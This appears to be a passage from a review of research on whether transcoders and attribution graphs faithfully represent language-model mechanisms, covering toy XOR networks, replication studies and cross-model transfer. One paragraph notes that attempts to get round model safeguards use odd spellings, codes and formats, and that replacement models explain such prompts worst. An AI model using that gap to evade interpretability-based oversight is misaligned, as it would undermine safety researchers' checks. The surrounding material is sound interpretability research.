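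An experiment on addition is harder to interpret. Earlier research had found that much of Llama 3.1 8B's ability to add depends on 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a transcoder that write to the same part of the residual stream, 63 of them closely aligned with neurons. Removing the contributions of all 87 cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 cut it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. They consider the 24 features artefacts of training. If the 24 were only artefacts, removing them along with the 63 should have made little further difference, but accuracy fell by another 45 percentage points. The 24 may matter only when the stronger features are gone.

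### Whether a second training run finds the same features

If a feature corresponds to something real in the target, a second transcoder trained on the same target should probably find it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had one with closely matching encoder and decoder vectors. The table shows the results for TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, here 64:

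| Features in the transcoder | Features that recur | Recurring features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 (30%) | 7,600 (78%) |
| 65,000 | 13,000 (20%) | 9,600 (74%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 (13%) | 11,100 (67%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 (8%) | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 (2%) | 10,500 (48%) |

A transcoder about 32 times as large had only slightly more than twice as many recurring features. Recurring features accounted for about 30% of activations in the smallest transcoder and 14% in the largest, so most of the features active on a typical token had no close match in the other run.

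Shabalin and Piotrowski's results don't fully support the claim in their summary that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the underlying layer. They also trained transcoders with JumpReLU, the function that Ameisen and colleagues use in their CLTs. With about 262,000 features, 67,000 recurred, but only 13,000 were neuron features. At least four in five of the recurring features therefore matched no single neuron, and the researchers leave them for future work.

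The difference may come from how the two kinds of transcoder train. In the TopK transcoders, many features that didn't match neurons stayed close to their random starting values, so it is unsurprising that different starting values gave different features. In the JumpReLU transcoder that the researchers checked, most of the active features moved well away from their starting values.

Recurrence across training runs is useful evidence of fidelity but doesn't establish it, because two transcoders trained with the same loss can learn the same wrong mechanism. A feature that fails to recur may still describe something real, since a concept can be divided up in several good ways. One run might learn separate features for "digital" in capitals and in lower case, while another separates its use in company names from its use in ordinary sentences. Both runs could support the claim that the model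 represents the word "digital", but they would not both support a claim about one particular feature.

### Comparing scores between papers

Fidelity figures published in 2026 range from 40% to nearly 99%, largely because they measure different things. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated median replacement scores for nine public sets of transcoders. The scores tended to fall as the target model grew, from 0.62 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.49 for Gemma 3 27B, and from 0.60 for Qwen 3 1.7B to 0.40 for Qwen 3 14B. The highest score was 0.66, for both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Like Ameisen and colleagues, Shabalin and Piotrowski used short passages in which the original model was right but not too confident.

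Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures for Qwen 3 in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how language models manage a store of facts about a user. For models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, top-1 agreement was between 97.3% and 98.7%, and KL divergence was below 0.003. Agreement was 97.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model, while transcoders from the same public collection had a median replacement score of 0.49 in the other study.

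The prompts explain part of this difference. Those in the memory study end partway through a structured answer, which leaves few sensible continuations. In one task, the model only has to choose between adding, updating, deleting or keeping a fact. The test was also small, at 150 prompts per model, so 98.7% and 97.3% correspond to 148 and 146 matches.

The treatment of error terms could matter even more. Mao and colleagues include them when building their graphs but don't specify whether they also included them when measuring agreement. If they did, the near-perfect figures don't measure the transcoders' fidelity.

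This affects one of their conclusions. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, they found features that help choose what to do with a memory, but no detectable effect from features for extracting facts or answering from them. They argue that the 98.7% agreement rules out poor transcoders as the reason. But even without error terms, a replacement model can predict the right token while its transcoders miss the features that the original model used to find it. Showing that the error nodes had little influence on those prompts would have been better evidence.

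Mazur and colleagues report another kind of score. Their graphs show what activates one chosen feature in FLUX.1, an image generator that processes text and image information in separate streams. For a chosen feature in the text stream, other features supplied 84% of its input. For one in the image stream, other features supplied 46%, error nodes 30%, and the model's initial inputs 12%, with the rest lost to pruning and other cutoffs. The error nodes here also include features that the search had no budget left to trace. These percentages cover only the last step before the chosen feature, like the 0.8 in the small graph, so a reader can't compare them with a replacement score.

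Even graphs with large gaps can suggest useful interventions. FLUX.1 often draws a red stop sign when someone asks for a white one. On a set of similar requests, it produced the right colour in 36% of images. Suppressing a feature for red raised this to 56%, and also suppressing three features chosen from its graph raised it to 82%.

However, that success is only modest evidence for the graph. When Mazur and colleagues instead chose three features that tended to be active at the same time as the red one, they got the right colour in 77% of images, which was not significantly different from the result with the graph's features. The graph's clearer advantage was that its features ruined the object in only 14% of images, compared with 22% for the other features.

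## When the surrogate reaches the same output by a different route

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a full-size language model, so researchers can't use a fidelity score to compare a transcoder with it directly. They can instead build a small network by hand and check whether a transcoder finds the steps they put in. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) does this with a logic problem. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output of the network but left out one of its two steps.

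### A network with two known steps

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Each input is +1 or −1, which gives 16 possible combinations, and the answer is true for four of them. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. Four neurons in the first layer look for differences:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

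If a is +1 and b is −1, then e is 1. In the opposite case f is 1, and if a and b are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. A single neuron in the second layer then combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Two differences give 2 − 1 = 1, while one or none gives 0. The second layer uses only the four results from the first layer.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 combinations, with 32 features available at each layer. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the combinations that make the answer true and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four detected pairs of equal inputs and cancelled the corresponding values. PLTs trained on the same network could not write to later layers, and their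 second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

A feature in such a table needs only one step. For example, this one recognises a = +1, b = −1, c = +1, d = −1:

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

It equals 1 for that combination and 0 for the other 15. Adding the corresponding features for the other three combinations where i is 1 gives the correct value of i every time, without calculating e, f, g or h first.

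Cutting a connection inside the original network can tell the two methods apart, while comparing outputs can't. If the second layer no longer receives e, f, g and h, then i is ReLU(−1), or 0, for every input, and the network gets all four true cases wrong. In the CLT's version, the first layer writes the answer directly, so the cut should change nothing.

Lange and colleagues recommend cutting the connection between layers as well as removing a neuron, because two layers may both contribute to an answer without the second depending on the first. The behaviour should survive the cut if the later layer only strengthens a feature that an earlier one has already written, but not if the later layer turns one feature into another.

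### Why training rewards the shortcut

When the answer is true, three of the original network's neurons are active, two in the first layer and one in the second. The lookup table needs one active feature. Both versions have zero reconstruction error, but the table has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it.

Writing to extra layers also adds little to a feature's penalty, which depends on the length of all its decoder vectors concatenated into one. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4, or 2. If four separate features each write a vector of length 1 to one layer, their lengths add up to 4. The tanh function in the penalty widens the gap. With the activations and the constant c all set to 1, the penalty is tanh(2), about 0.96, for the single feature and 4 × tanh(1), about 3.05, for the four.

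The size of the table doesn't prevent this, because the penalty counts only the features active on a given input. Doing a computation in fewer steps usually takes many more units. If the problem had ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the two-step method would need 21 neurons, but a table would need a feature for each of 1,024 true combinations. When all ten pairs differ, however, only one of the table's features is active, compared with 11 neurons in the two-step method.

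The total number of features, which the researchers fix before training, limits the size of the table a CLT can hold. A CLT with millions of features can hold a large table, but not one with an entry for every combination of words. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible for many of a language model's computations, in which case the CLT would have to keep more of the intermediate steps.

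### Memorising one example

PLTs can also learn the wrong mechanism, although they have less room to diverge because each one has to match the model after a single layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to making two sorting programs agree on the contents of memory after every step, which would probably make them the same program. But Olah also gives an example in which a transcoder for one layer learns the wrong mechanism.

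The layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these units. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was a single repeated list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activated on this list and produced all three outputs together, although the original layer still handled each number separately.

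A simplified version of that feature outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) in each of the first three places. For the repeated list, this correctly gives 1, 1 and 1. If the first number falls to 0.7, the outputs should be 0.7, 1 and 1, but the feature gives 0.7 in all three places.

Such features appeared when the example was repeated often enough and the sparsity penalty was strong enough, and more of one could make up for less of the other. Language models train on a lot of repeated text, such as software licences, and may well memorise some of it. A transcoder feature for a particular licence could therefore be an accurate copy of something in the model or a product of the transcoder's own training.

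### Evidence from language models

Lange and colleagues looked for signs of the shortcut in OpenAI's GPT-2 by training a CLT and a set of PLTs with about 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers throughout. They also made attribution graphs for dozens of prompts on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. With a CLT, nearly all of the direct support for the predicted word came from features in the first two layers, whereas with PLTs it built up steadily from layer to layer.

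This fits the theory, but a CLT that worked as intended would also favour early layers, because it is designed to merge repeated copies of a feature into one. The evidence shows that CLTs move computation to earlier layers, but not whether they skip steps the original model performs.

The Copenhagen example has the same ambiguity. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthen each other through later layers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this interaction does not appear in the CLT graph. If it happens in the model, the CLT is unfaithful on this prompt, and suppressing the Denmark features partway through should weaken later Copenhagen features in a way the CLT graph wouldn't predict. Merging the steps still has a practical advantage, because a long chain is useless to a researcher if the transcoder has missed one of its steps.

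The PLT and CLT graphs differ most clearly on the MIT licence, a standard text that lets people "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies of software. Gemma 2 predicts "sell" after "or". In the PLT graph, two groups of features produce this prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. On this account, Gemma combines general grammar with some memory of the licence. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its "sell" features connect mainly to features in the first two layers that respond to particular words or to almost anything, which suggests that Gemma has simply memorised the text.

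To test the verb-list features, the researchers had a language model write 20 new prompts with such lists and 20 control prompts. The features were active where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the controls. Pushing the features in the negative direction made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell", and made it favour words such as "publishing" and "licensing" on a licence the researchers had invented.

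These tests make it likely that Gemma has some general mechanism for verb forms that the CLT doesn't capture. They are weaker evidence that Gemma uses it to complete the real licence, because an intervention can change an answer through a route that the model wasn't using. Lange and colleagues also caution that, without a known true circuit, they can't rule out that the CLT is right and the PLTs' intermediate step is an artifact. A single missing feature could also be a flaw in this particular CLT.

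Shabalin and Piotrowski found another possible sign in public CLTs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They tentatively suggest that the connections between layers are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly combined the work of neurons in several layers would also not resemble any single neuron.

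### Comparisons with a partly known mechanism

A few tasks allow a more direct check because the original model's mechanism is already known. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 must continue with a number above 11. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found neurons that do this by lowering the scores of years before the starting year and raising those of later ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on GPT-2 and looked for the same mechanism.

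The CLT did have relevant features. One of the most influential was active just before the larger years in lists of dates, even in Roman numerals. But it mostly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it could support the wrong answer 62 when the starting year was 1790. The known neurons adjust to the starting year, as the task requires. Goodfire couldn't explain the difference. Part of it may come from choosing the features using only the 1711 prompt, where promoting large numbers nearly always helps. Another feature was active only for starting years ending in a number between 06 and 14, so the CLT may divide the task among many narrow features that work correctly together.

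Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *Sparse Transformer* by training a language model whose units were known in advance. They trained it on simple children's stories and let each MLP layer use only 8 of its 8,192 neurons at a time, so every MLP output is a sum of at most eight known vectors. They then trained a transcoder on one layer with 8,192 features, eight active at a time, so a perfect copy of the layer was possible.

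The transcoder's normalised error was 1%, but when the researchers matched each neuron's output vector to the closest one in the transcoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465. These results come from one layer of a small model, though it is a model of ordinary language. The transcoder had enough features to match the neurons, but it found a different set of vectors that gave almost the same sums.

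### Several circuits for one behaviour

These comparisons assume that the target has one true mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on a network small enough to search almost completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed a single XOR.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to every neuron. On average, about 536 interpretations fitted each circuit's activity, for a total of 45,543.

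Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms. One checks that at least one of the inputs A and B is true and that they are not both true. The other checks whether A is true without B, or B without A. For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They then replaced an intermediate result with the value it would have for a different input, in both the algorithm and the network, and checked whether the two still gave the same answer. They found 159 ways of matching intermediate results to neurons that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

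The totals exaggerate the number of really different explanations, because two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one superfluous connection. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, since they describe different intermediate steps and both passed a strict test involving interventions. The median number of circuit interpretations also grew with the network, from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

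Training a network on several logic problems at once reduced the number of explanations, at least for up to four problems. That might help with language models, which have to use the same parts for many tasks. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

Interventions on the target are therefore a useful check but not a decisive one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses this using the Dallas example. When researchers suppressed some features and switched on others, Claude itself answered "Sacramento". The test is partly independent of the replacement model, because a replacement model with the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that don't occur in Claude. But the features came from the transcoder, so the test isn't fully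 independent.

An attempt to repeat another finding about Claude had a similar outcome. Lindsey and colleagues had reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes: features for a word such as "rabbit" are already active at the line break before the line that ends with it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes a replication with smaller open models and public CLTs. Interventions produced an effect of the same shape as in Claude, but the researchers found no features for the planned word at the line break in any test. The result doesn't refute the original finding, because the smaller models may not plan as Claude does, but it shows that researchers can reproduce the effect of an intervention without finding the mechanism that was supposed to explain it.

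How the researchers searched for features also affected their conclusions. When they looked for features whose output resembled the rhyming word, they found ones that act just before the model writes it. When they traced influence backwards instead, they found features that seemed to be involved in planning.

### New kinds of input

A surrogate with the wrong mechanism may match its target on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration with transformers trained on sequences of brackets. The models had to close each bracket with the right type, which meant keeping track of 20 types nested up to ten deep.

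The researchers simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer's attention goes. With these vectors reduced to as few as four dimensions, the simplified model still made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. It kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer details that the original needed for new patterns.

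Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, making the original model look more accurate than it was. The researchers forced attention to go entirely to the bracket with the highest score. This surrogate matched the original on new patterns, but on sequences nested more than ten deep it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% right.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and their simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest where a model had to copy a name from earlier in the code. In one case, with a single attention head simplified, the two versions agreed on 75% of such words in Java but on as few as 61% in the new languages. Deeper nesting in Java code produced no clear gap, perhaps because real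 code contains other clues to the right bracket. The effect therefore depends on the task as well as on how unfamiliar the input is.

Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty with the retina. For years they studied it using simple bars and grids. When they later used more natural scenes, they found cells that bars and grids could not have revealed, which respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

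Transcoders simplify the model in a different way, and researchers train them on much more varied text. Ameisen and colleagues hope that the varied text, together with matching the model at every layer, makes divergence less likely. They acknowledge that even a cross-layer transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function and fail on unusual inputs.

The scrambled request for malware, where error nodes hid the source of Claude's refusal, is one such input. Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the prompt looks so little like ordinary text. People trying to get round a model's safeguards often use strange spellings, codes and formats because these, too, are unlike ordinary text. A CLT is therefore likely to be least accurate on the prompts where safety researchers most need to explain why the model refused or failed to refuse.

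Frozen attention can hide the important step even on an ordinary prompt. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it chose B. The attribution graph traces this choice to features active on the text after "(B)" and to the letter itself, but it doesn't show how Claude identified 1945 as correct. After further work by hand, the team found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these matter. The researchers could only guess how attention uses these features to select the letter.

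A careful reader can at least see these gaps. A graph full of error nodes is obviously incomplete, and researchers know that every graph leaves out how the model computes where to attend. But the lookup table for the XOR network has no error nodes, and a reader couldn't tell from its graph that a step is missing.

### Whether the mechanism matters if the predictions are right

Some researchers think an unfaithful surrogate is a problem only if it wrongly predicts how the target will behave on new inputs. In their view, the XOR example would be more convincing if the lookup table and the original network gave different answers on some input.

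Allowing inputs other than +1 and −1 makes such a case easy to find. One example is a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1. In the original network, e is 2 and the other three first-layer neurons are 0, so i is 1, even though c and d are equal. A table of four features like the one above gives 0. That answer looks more sensible, but it is wrong about the network the table is supposed to explain.

Lange agrees that a faithful surrogate should usually behave like its target on new data, but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. Their outputs would match on every input, however unusual, but a surrogate that used one method would not explain a model that used the other.

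Méloux and colleagues describe a similar choice. An explanation used only to predict or control a model may not need to be unique, just as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. But finding out what the model is really doing requires stricter criteria.

For safety, the two positions are closer than they seem. If a surrogate matched its target on every possible input, its mechanism wouldn't matter for predicting the target's behaviour. But nobody can test every input, and researchers study mechanisms partly to judge the cases they haven't tested. They may also want to monitor or alter an intermediate step. Someone who relied on the XOR lookup table would conclude that cutting the connection between the layers was harmless, which would be false of the original network even if its inputs were always +1 or −1. A surrogate that is unfaithful in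 this way will also fail the more practical test, if that test includes predicting the effects of changes inside the target.

### Training more faithful transcoders

Olah's proposed remedy is to make a transcoder match how a layer responds to small changes as well as what it outputs. Training would add a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating both Jacobians in full would take a lot of computation, so Olah multiplies each by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives an equivalent penalty on average. In the absolute-value example, the penalty removed the feature for the repeated list, although some other features remained slightly distorted. It should also penalize the XOR shortcut, because the second layer's real output changes with e, f, g and h while the CLT's imitation of it doesn't.

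A transcoder could still satisfy the penalty without learning the right mechanism. It could use barely active features with large weights, which affect the Jacobian but add little to the sparsity penalty. Olah finds that a tanh penalty helps prevent this. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also not be desirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian will contain one strong response for that feature and nine weak ones that are side effects of sharing. Copying the weak responses would make the transcoder harder to interpret without explaining anything useful.

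Lange and colleagues would instead change the penalty that favors the shortcut. One option is to measure the length of each of a feature's decoder vectors separately and add them up, so that writing to four layers is penalized about four times as much as writing to one. In an informal trial on CLTs for Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active features were spread across the layers and made the penalty harder to tune.

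Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five would reduce the number of decoder tables from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute. Lange and colleagues have not systematically tested this. The limit would prevent a feature from skipping dozens of layers, but a shortcut could still fit within it, as the one in the two-layer XOR network would.

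Shabalin and Piotrowski keep transcoders closer to the original model by starting each feature's encoder vector near that of a real neuron instead of at a random point. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features with neuron-like encoders from 11% to 92%, using a looser threshold than for their "neuron features". Training also reached the same loss faster. But these features resemble neurons partly because they started near them, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of faithfulness than if a transcoder had found the neurons from a random start.

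## Using one language model to draw conclusions about another

Outsiders who study an open model in place of a closed one can't check their findings by intervening in the closed model, the way Anthropic's researchers can with Claude. Cost creates a similar problem even when a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are public. Shao, Cohen and colleagues note in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) that most circuit searches use models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so any conclusion about larger models is an extrapolation.

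### Comparing models through their outputs

Chlenski and colleagues worked out how much an outsider can learn from the token probabilities that some providers return. Their main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 passages, each with a true-or-false question. For each prompt, they calculated a model's log-odds:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

The log-odds are positive if the model favours "true" and move further from zero as it becomes more confident. They also reveal a little about the model's internals. The formula that turns logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from both, so ℓ is simply the difference between the two logits. If z is the model's final vector and u is a token's stored vector, then:

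ℓ = z · (u_true − u_false)

The team deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time to find out which parts produced the answer. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 90% and "false" 10%, so ℓ is 2.2. Without a certain sentence, the probabilities are 60% and 40%, and ℓ falls to 0.4. The sentence's attribution is the difference, 1.8. A negative attribution means the sentence made "false" more likely.

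The team then compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families in four ways. Each score is an r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other model's values explains.

| Type of fidelity | What it compares | Access needed | Median on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The two models' log-odds | Token probabilities | 0.72 |
| Attribution | The two models' attributions for each sentence | Token probabilities | 0.45 |
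| Mechanistic | Internal measurements, such as attention to each sentence | Weights of both models | 0.90 for attention |
| Cross-level | The surrogate's internal measurements and the target's attributions | Weights of the surrogate, token probabilities of the target | 0.002 for attention |

The attribution score of 0.45 shows real but limited agreement. The score was still about 0.18 when the team shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role, in prompts where the models had given the same answers. Random variation between runs limits the score to about 0.91 for the noisiest pair, so noise explains little of the disagreement. Agreement fell to 0.17 when the team deleted single words.

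Attention patterns agree closely between models but barely predict which sentences push another model towards "true" or "false", partly because attributions can be negative and attention can't. Attention in an open model explains about 20% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, ignoring their sign. Some of that is due to the question, which gets the most attention and has the largest effect in every model. The distance the surrogate's final vector moves when a sentence is deleted is a better predictor. Among sentences in the passage, it explains about 43% of the variation in the size of the other model's attributions.

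The team repeated the comparison on three other benchmarks: ANLI (whether one statement follows from another), WinoGrande (which of two options fits a blank) and RACE (multiple-choice reading comprehension). Across seven settings, counting variants, prediction fidelity exceeded attribution fidelity in 360 of the 385 comparisons between pairs of models.

### Holding the answer fixed

Much of the measured prediction fidelity comes from mixing questions whose answer is "true" with questions whose answer is "false". Two competent models will usually have positive log-odds on the first kind and negative log-odds on the second, which alone produces a high r², even if the models are confident about different questions. These results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that models agree on answers more than on the reasons for them.

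Chlenski and colleagues therefore recalculated both scores with the correct answer held fixed:

| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Answer is "true" and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Answer is "false" and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap narrows or disappears in the second and third rows and reverses in the last two, so the headline comparison is weak evidence that models agree on answers for different reasons. Attribution fidelity is still only moderate in every row, which means a surrogate's explanation can easily be wrong about the target. Prediction fidelity remains useful for choosing a surrogate, because the model pairs that scored highest on it also tended to score highest on attribution fidelity.

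Agreement also varies widely between prompts, which an average does not show. The team measured how often Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model, and GPT-4o, a closed one, relied most on the same sentence of the passage. They ranked the prompts by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's answer, which requires no access to GPT-4o. In the top third, the two models had the same top sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched GPT-4o 63% of the time in the top third, and chance would give 29%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where the top sentences matched.

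The method works less well when the audited model answers wrongly, which is when an auditor would most want it. When a closed or hosted model answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, their top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even in Qwen's top third. Qwen also answered "true" to most of the prompts in that third. A passage often states a true answer in one sentence, but an answer may be false because of something the passage doesn't mention, which deleting a sentence can't reveal.

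All four benchmarks are classification tasks, in which the model chooses from a short list of answers. People mostly use language models to write open-ended text, where there is no single pair of tokens to compare. Even in classification, when GPT-4.1 is almost certain of one answer, it may not return a probability for the other, so model pairs involving GPT-4.1 typically lost about a quarter of their sentences. Deleting sentences also shows only which inputs matter. Two models could rely on the same sentence and process it differently, as the two XOR networks did with the same inputs.

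### Similar internal vectors

With open models, researchers can compare the internal vectors directly. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compares sixteen models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is close to 1 if two models represent the same pairs of problems as similar. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

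Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode problems similarly but reason about them differently. The high CKA score is weaker evidence of similar encoding than it appears, because pairs of untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864. Much of the similarity may therefore come from the transformer design and the shared input. Vectors were also slightly more similar between models that gave different answers to a problem (0.951) than between models that gave the same answer (0.906). A high CKA is poor evidence that a finding about one model's reasoning will hold in another.

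### What makes two mechanisms the same

To test whether a mechanism found in one language model also exists in another, researchers must first decide what would count as the same mechanism. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways in which parts of two models can correspond. One such part is an induction head, an attention head that copies "Sally" from an earlier "Aunt Sally" when "Aunt" appears again.

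| Correspondence | What it would mean for induction heads |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both models have heads that do this copying |
| Positional | The heads are at similar depths |
| Developmental | They appear at similar points in training |
| Relational | They work with the same kinds of other parts, such as an earlier head that attends to the previous token |
| Configurational | Their weights or activations have a similar geometry |

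Trott considers functional correspondence the minimum for treating two mechanisms as the same. Other kinds of correspondence can strengthen the case, but two mechanisms may correspond in one way and not in another.

To test two of the five, Trott studied Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data. The study covered four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and nine training runs of each size with different random starting values. At 16 points in training, Trott measured how much of each head's attention went to the token immediately before the current one:

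R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence, and A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that token i gives to the previous token. The sum starts at the second token.

Heads that mostly attend to the previous token appeared at about the same time in every run, after around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Trott found that the growth curves of the strongest such head had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. In larger models, these heads appeared slightly earlier and became stronger. Their position was less consistent. In the smallest model, they were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and their positions matched little between sizes.

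The correlations slightly overstate how consistent the timing is, since any two curves that rise once at around the same time will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions, so the study doesn't establish functional correspondence. Outsiders can rarely use developmental correspondence, because few developers release versions of a model from partway through training.

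*What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code models on two programming languages and found a similar split. The same concepts had their own circuits in both models, but the circuits were in different layers and developed differently from layer to layer. A comparison of only two models can't show whether differences in design, data or starting values were responsible.

### From smaller models to larger ones

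Researchers can test whether a circuit carries over by finding it in both models and counting the shared parts, but little overlap is weak evidence that the models work differently, because circuits can differ even within one model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for the circuit behind a single task under five sets of input conditions, in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The core common to all five circuits fell from 71% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest, but the parts specific to one condition usually worked about as well under another. In all but the smallest model, keeping the connections found in at least three of the five circuits recovered nearly all the accuracy that the common core lacked.

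Shao and colleagues test a circuit by its function instead. They first score how much each attention head and MLP layer in a small model matters for a task. A table of learned numbers, W, converts these scores into predicted scores for the parts of a larger model:

predicted scores = small model's scores × W

To train W, the researchers give the large model an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information, then restore each part's original activity in proportion to its predicted score. Training rewards W for recovering the original answer while restoring few parts. This training requires full access to the large model, so the method can save researchers work but can't help an outsider study a closed model.

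The predicted circuit's score is how much of the large model's performance it recovers, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The table gives the scores for multiple-choice questions. The last column, calculated from those scores, is the share of the improvement over a random circuit that the prediction achieves.

| Small model → large model | Random W | Predicted circuit | Circuit found directly | Predicted ÷ direct | Share of improvement over random |
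|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | About 100% |
| Llama 3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report the ratio in the fifth column as the recovery rate, but a random circuit would recover about a quarter of the direct score in most rows. Very little carried over in the Qwen models compared with that random baseline. The one apparent success, on the 3-billion-parameter Llama, has a weak comparison, because the direct method scored no better than 0.28 there on three of the six tasks. The predicted scores are also the best of several training setups, and the test had only 50 questions.

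The smaller Llama's importance scores do carry some information about the 3-billion-parameter model. When the researchers scrambled them, the predicted circuit for the larger model scored 0.27 instead of 0.48. W was also useful on tasks outside its training data. But the results give little support for assuming that a circuit found in a small model will also exist in one several times larger, even within the same family.

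A mechanism's location can change abruptly with model size. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) tested models on sentences such as "When Ann and Tom left, Tom gave the key to", which a model should complete with "Ann". The most important attention head was in the last layer of the Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, but in the first layer of the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion. Someone who studied only the smallest version would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong layer of the larger ones.

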